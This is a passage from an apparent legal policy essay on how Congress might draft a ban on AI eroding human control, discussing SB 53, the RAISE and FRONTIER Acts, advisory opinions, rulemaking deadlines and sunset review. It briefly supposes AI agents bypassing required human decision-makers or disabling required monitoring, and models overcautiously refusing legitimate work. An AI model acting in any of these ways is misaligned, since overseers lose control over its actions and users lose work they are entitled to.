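Current texts do little to guard against this. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The President can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. In October 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force while the FTC was investigating AI companies, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The same official is therefore helping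 to shape the administration's AI policy and deciding which AI companies to pursue, though this does not show that he would protect the government's own systems.

Letting state attorneys general bring cases too would help, because a federal agency could not then quietly let the law go unenforced, and judges would decide what its words mean. But states generally cannot regulate how the federal government operates, so only Congress could apply the ban to federal agencies. Congress would have to do so expressly and let someone outside the executive branch sue. Otherwise the ban would apply least to the federal government, whose decisions matter most.

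### Training a model before the rule is clear

A company that learns a contract is illegal can stop enforcing it the next day. A developer has to decide months before release how a model should respond when, for example, someone asks it to help avoid a vote, and there may be no rule or ruling to guide that decision. A model trained to be too cautious may refuse legitimate work for officials. If the model is too permissive, thousands of customers may use it unlawfully, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back.

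But training is only one way to comply. A developer can change its instructions to a model, restrict the model's tools or add outside monitoring much faster than it can train a new model. Doubtful cases are also easier to handle than they were for International Harvester, which had to set a price and had no safe option. An agent that may be about to bypass a decision-maker can stop and ask that person. This takes some time, but it tends to preserve the control that the law is meant to protect. Asking stops working if the agent does it so often that people approve every request without reading it.

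The sample clause could also excuse a developer that published its policy for such cases beforehand, followed it, and had no reason to think it inadequate. SB 53 similarly penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Developers have excellent notice of rules they wrote themselves, but an agency would need the power to reject an empty policy.

### Listed examples alongside the test

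Congress could combine the general test with a short list of examples, such as disabling legally required monitoring and bypassing a legally required human decision. The Senate narrowly rejected this approach to unfair competition in 1914. The risk is that courts often limit a general phrase to things that resemble the examples before it. The Supreme Court reasoned in roughly this way in McBoyle when it held that a federal vehicle-theft law did not cover airplanes.

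Bad examples can also make the general phrase less clear. The clause that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson* followed a list of four types of crime that differed greatly in how dangerous they were, including burglary and the use of explosives. The Court compared the wording to a list of colors that includes navy blue and ends with other "shades of red".

A drafter could avoid both problems by giving the examples a different legal effect. A listed act would violate the law whatever its benefits, and even a first violation could lead to a penalty. Any other act would be judged under the three conditions, and a violation would lead only to an order. The city that bypassed its council could not then defend itself by arguing that it had saved money, and the insurer with human reviewers would not risk a penalty for misjudging an unsettled standard.

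### Orders, advice and deadlines

The FTC Act's approach of issuing an order first and a penalty later would suit the unlisted conduct, as long as the order is specific enough to obey. The FRONTIER Act is a useful template. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an AI model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give much more detail than LabMD received, by describing the dangerous acts or circumstances "with reasonable particularity", explaining the restrictions, setting a timeline and stating what would end them.

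The same bill also contains an open-ended test, similar to the third condition in 45(n), under which risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to apply this test at least every six months and recommend corrections. They could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one or refusing it access, but the bill sets no penalty for failing the test. The sponsors have thus attached the heavy penalties to duties a company can easily understand. But a developer could accept the assessment, respond to every recommendation on time and still do little to reduce the risk, unless the danger became imminent.

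Advisory opinions would help companies that want an answer before they act. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to slow their AI development, and four customers soon sued both companies, as well as Google and SpaceXAI, for allegedly coordinating the slowdown in violation of antitrust law. Whether or not the suit has merit, it shows that a broad law can also discourage caution. The FTC already gives advisory opinions on some new questions. It can withdraw an opinion, but it does not pursue a company for relying on it in good faith if the company disclosed all the relevant facts.

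The Federal Election Commission's procedure would be a better model for AI, because the commission has to answer a complete request within 60 days and anyone in a materially indistinguishable situation can rely on the answer. But a company would have to describe what its system will do, which is hard when the developer itself is unsure.

Congress could also require an agency to write rules by a deadline. The RAISE Act lets New York's new AI office write rules "as needed", with no deadline. The FRONTIER Act gives federal officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and requires a yearly review of them. An explicit instruction to write rules would also answer many of the questions about agency authority that doomed the FTC's ban on non-compete agreements.

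Agencies often miss deadlines, so the statute should say what happens if they do. If penalties have to wait for the rules, companies gain from every delay. In 1984 Congress addressed this problem in hazardous waste law: bans on burying certain wastes would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to write treatment standards in time. An AI law could similarly set a strict default, such as human approval for every listed decision, that takes effect on a fixed date unless the agency has adopted something better. Companies would know the default years in advance and have a reason to help the agency finish its work.

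### Scheduled review by Congress

Regular review could keep a bad definition from lasting for decades. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of who is regulated, so nobody has to revisit "loss of control". In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, a sensible concern, since developers need fair notice. By contrast, New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports from 2028.

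Legislatures do not have to follow recommendations. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The next Congress may therefore be more willing to pass AI legislation, but those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

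The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put more pressure on Congress. Its testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress an updated plan for regulation every year. The Secretary could also propose a new definition of which AI systems the law covers, but only a resolution enacted by Congress could put it into effect. Elected legislators would be responsible for any change, although a single stalled vote could keep an outdated definition in force.

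An expiration date is reasonable for a testing program but riskier for a ban on eroding human control, because companies that disliked the ban could get rid of it by persuading Congress to do nothing. Congress could instead let only the ban's general test expire and keep the listed examples permanently. To renew the general test, Congress would have to consider how courts and agencies had interpreted it, and it could add to the list the conduct they had clearly condemned.
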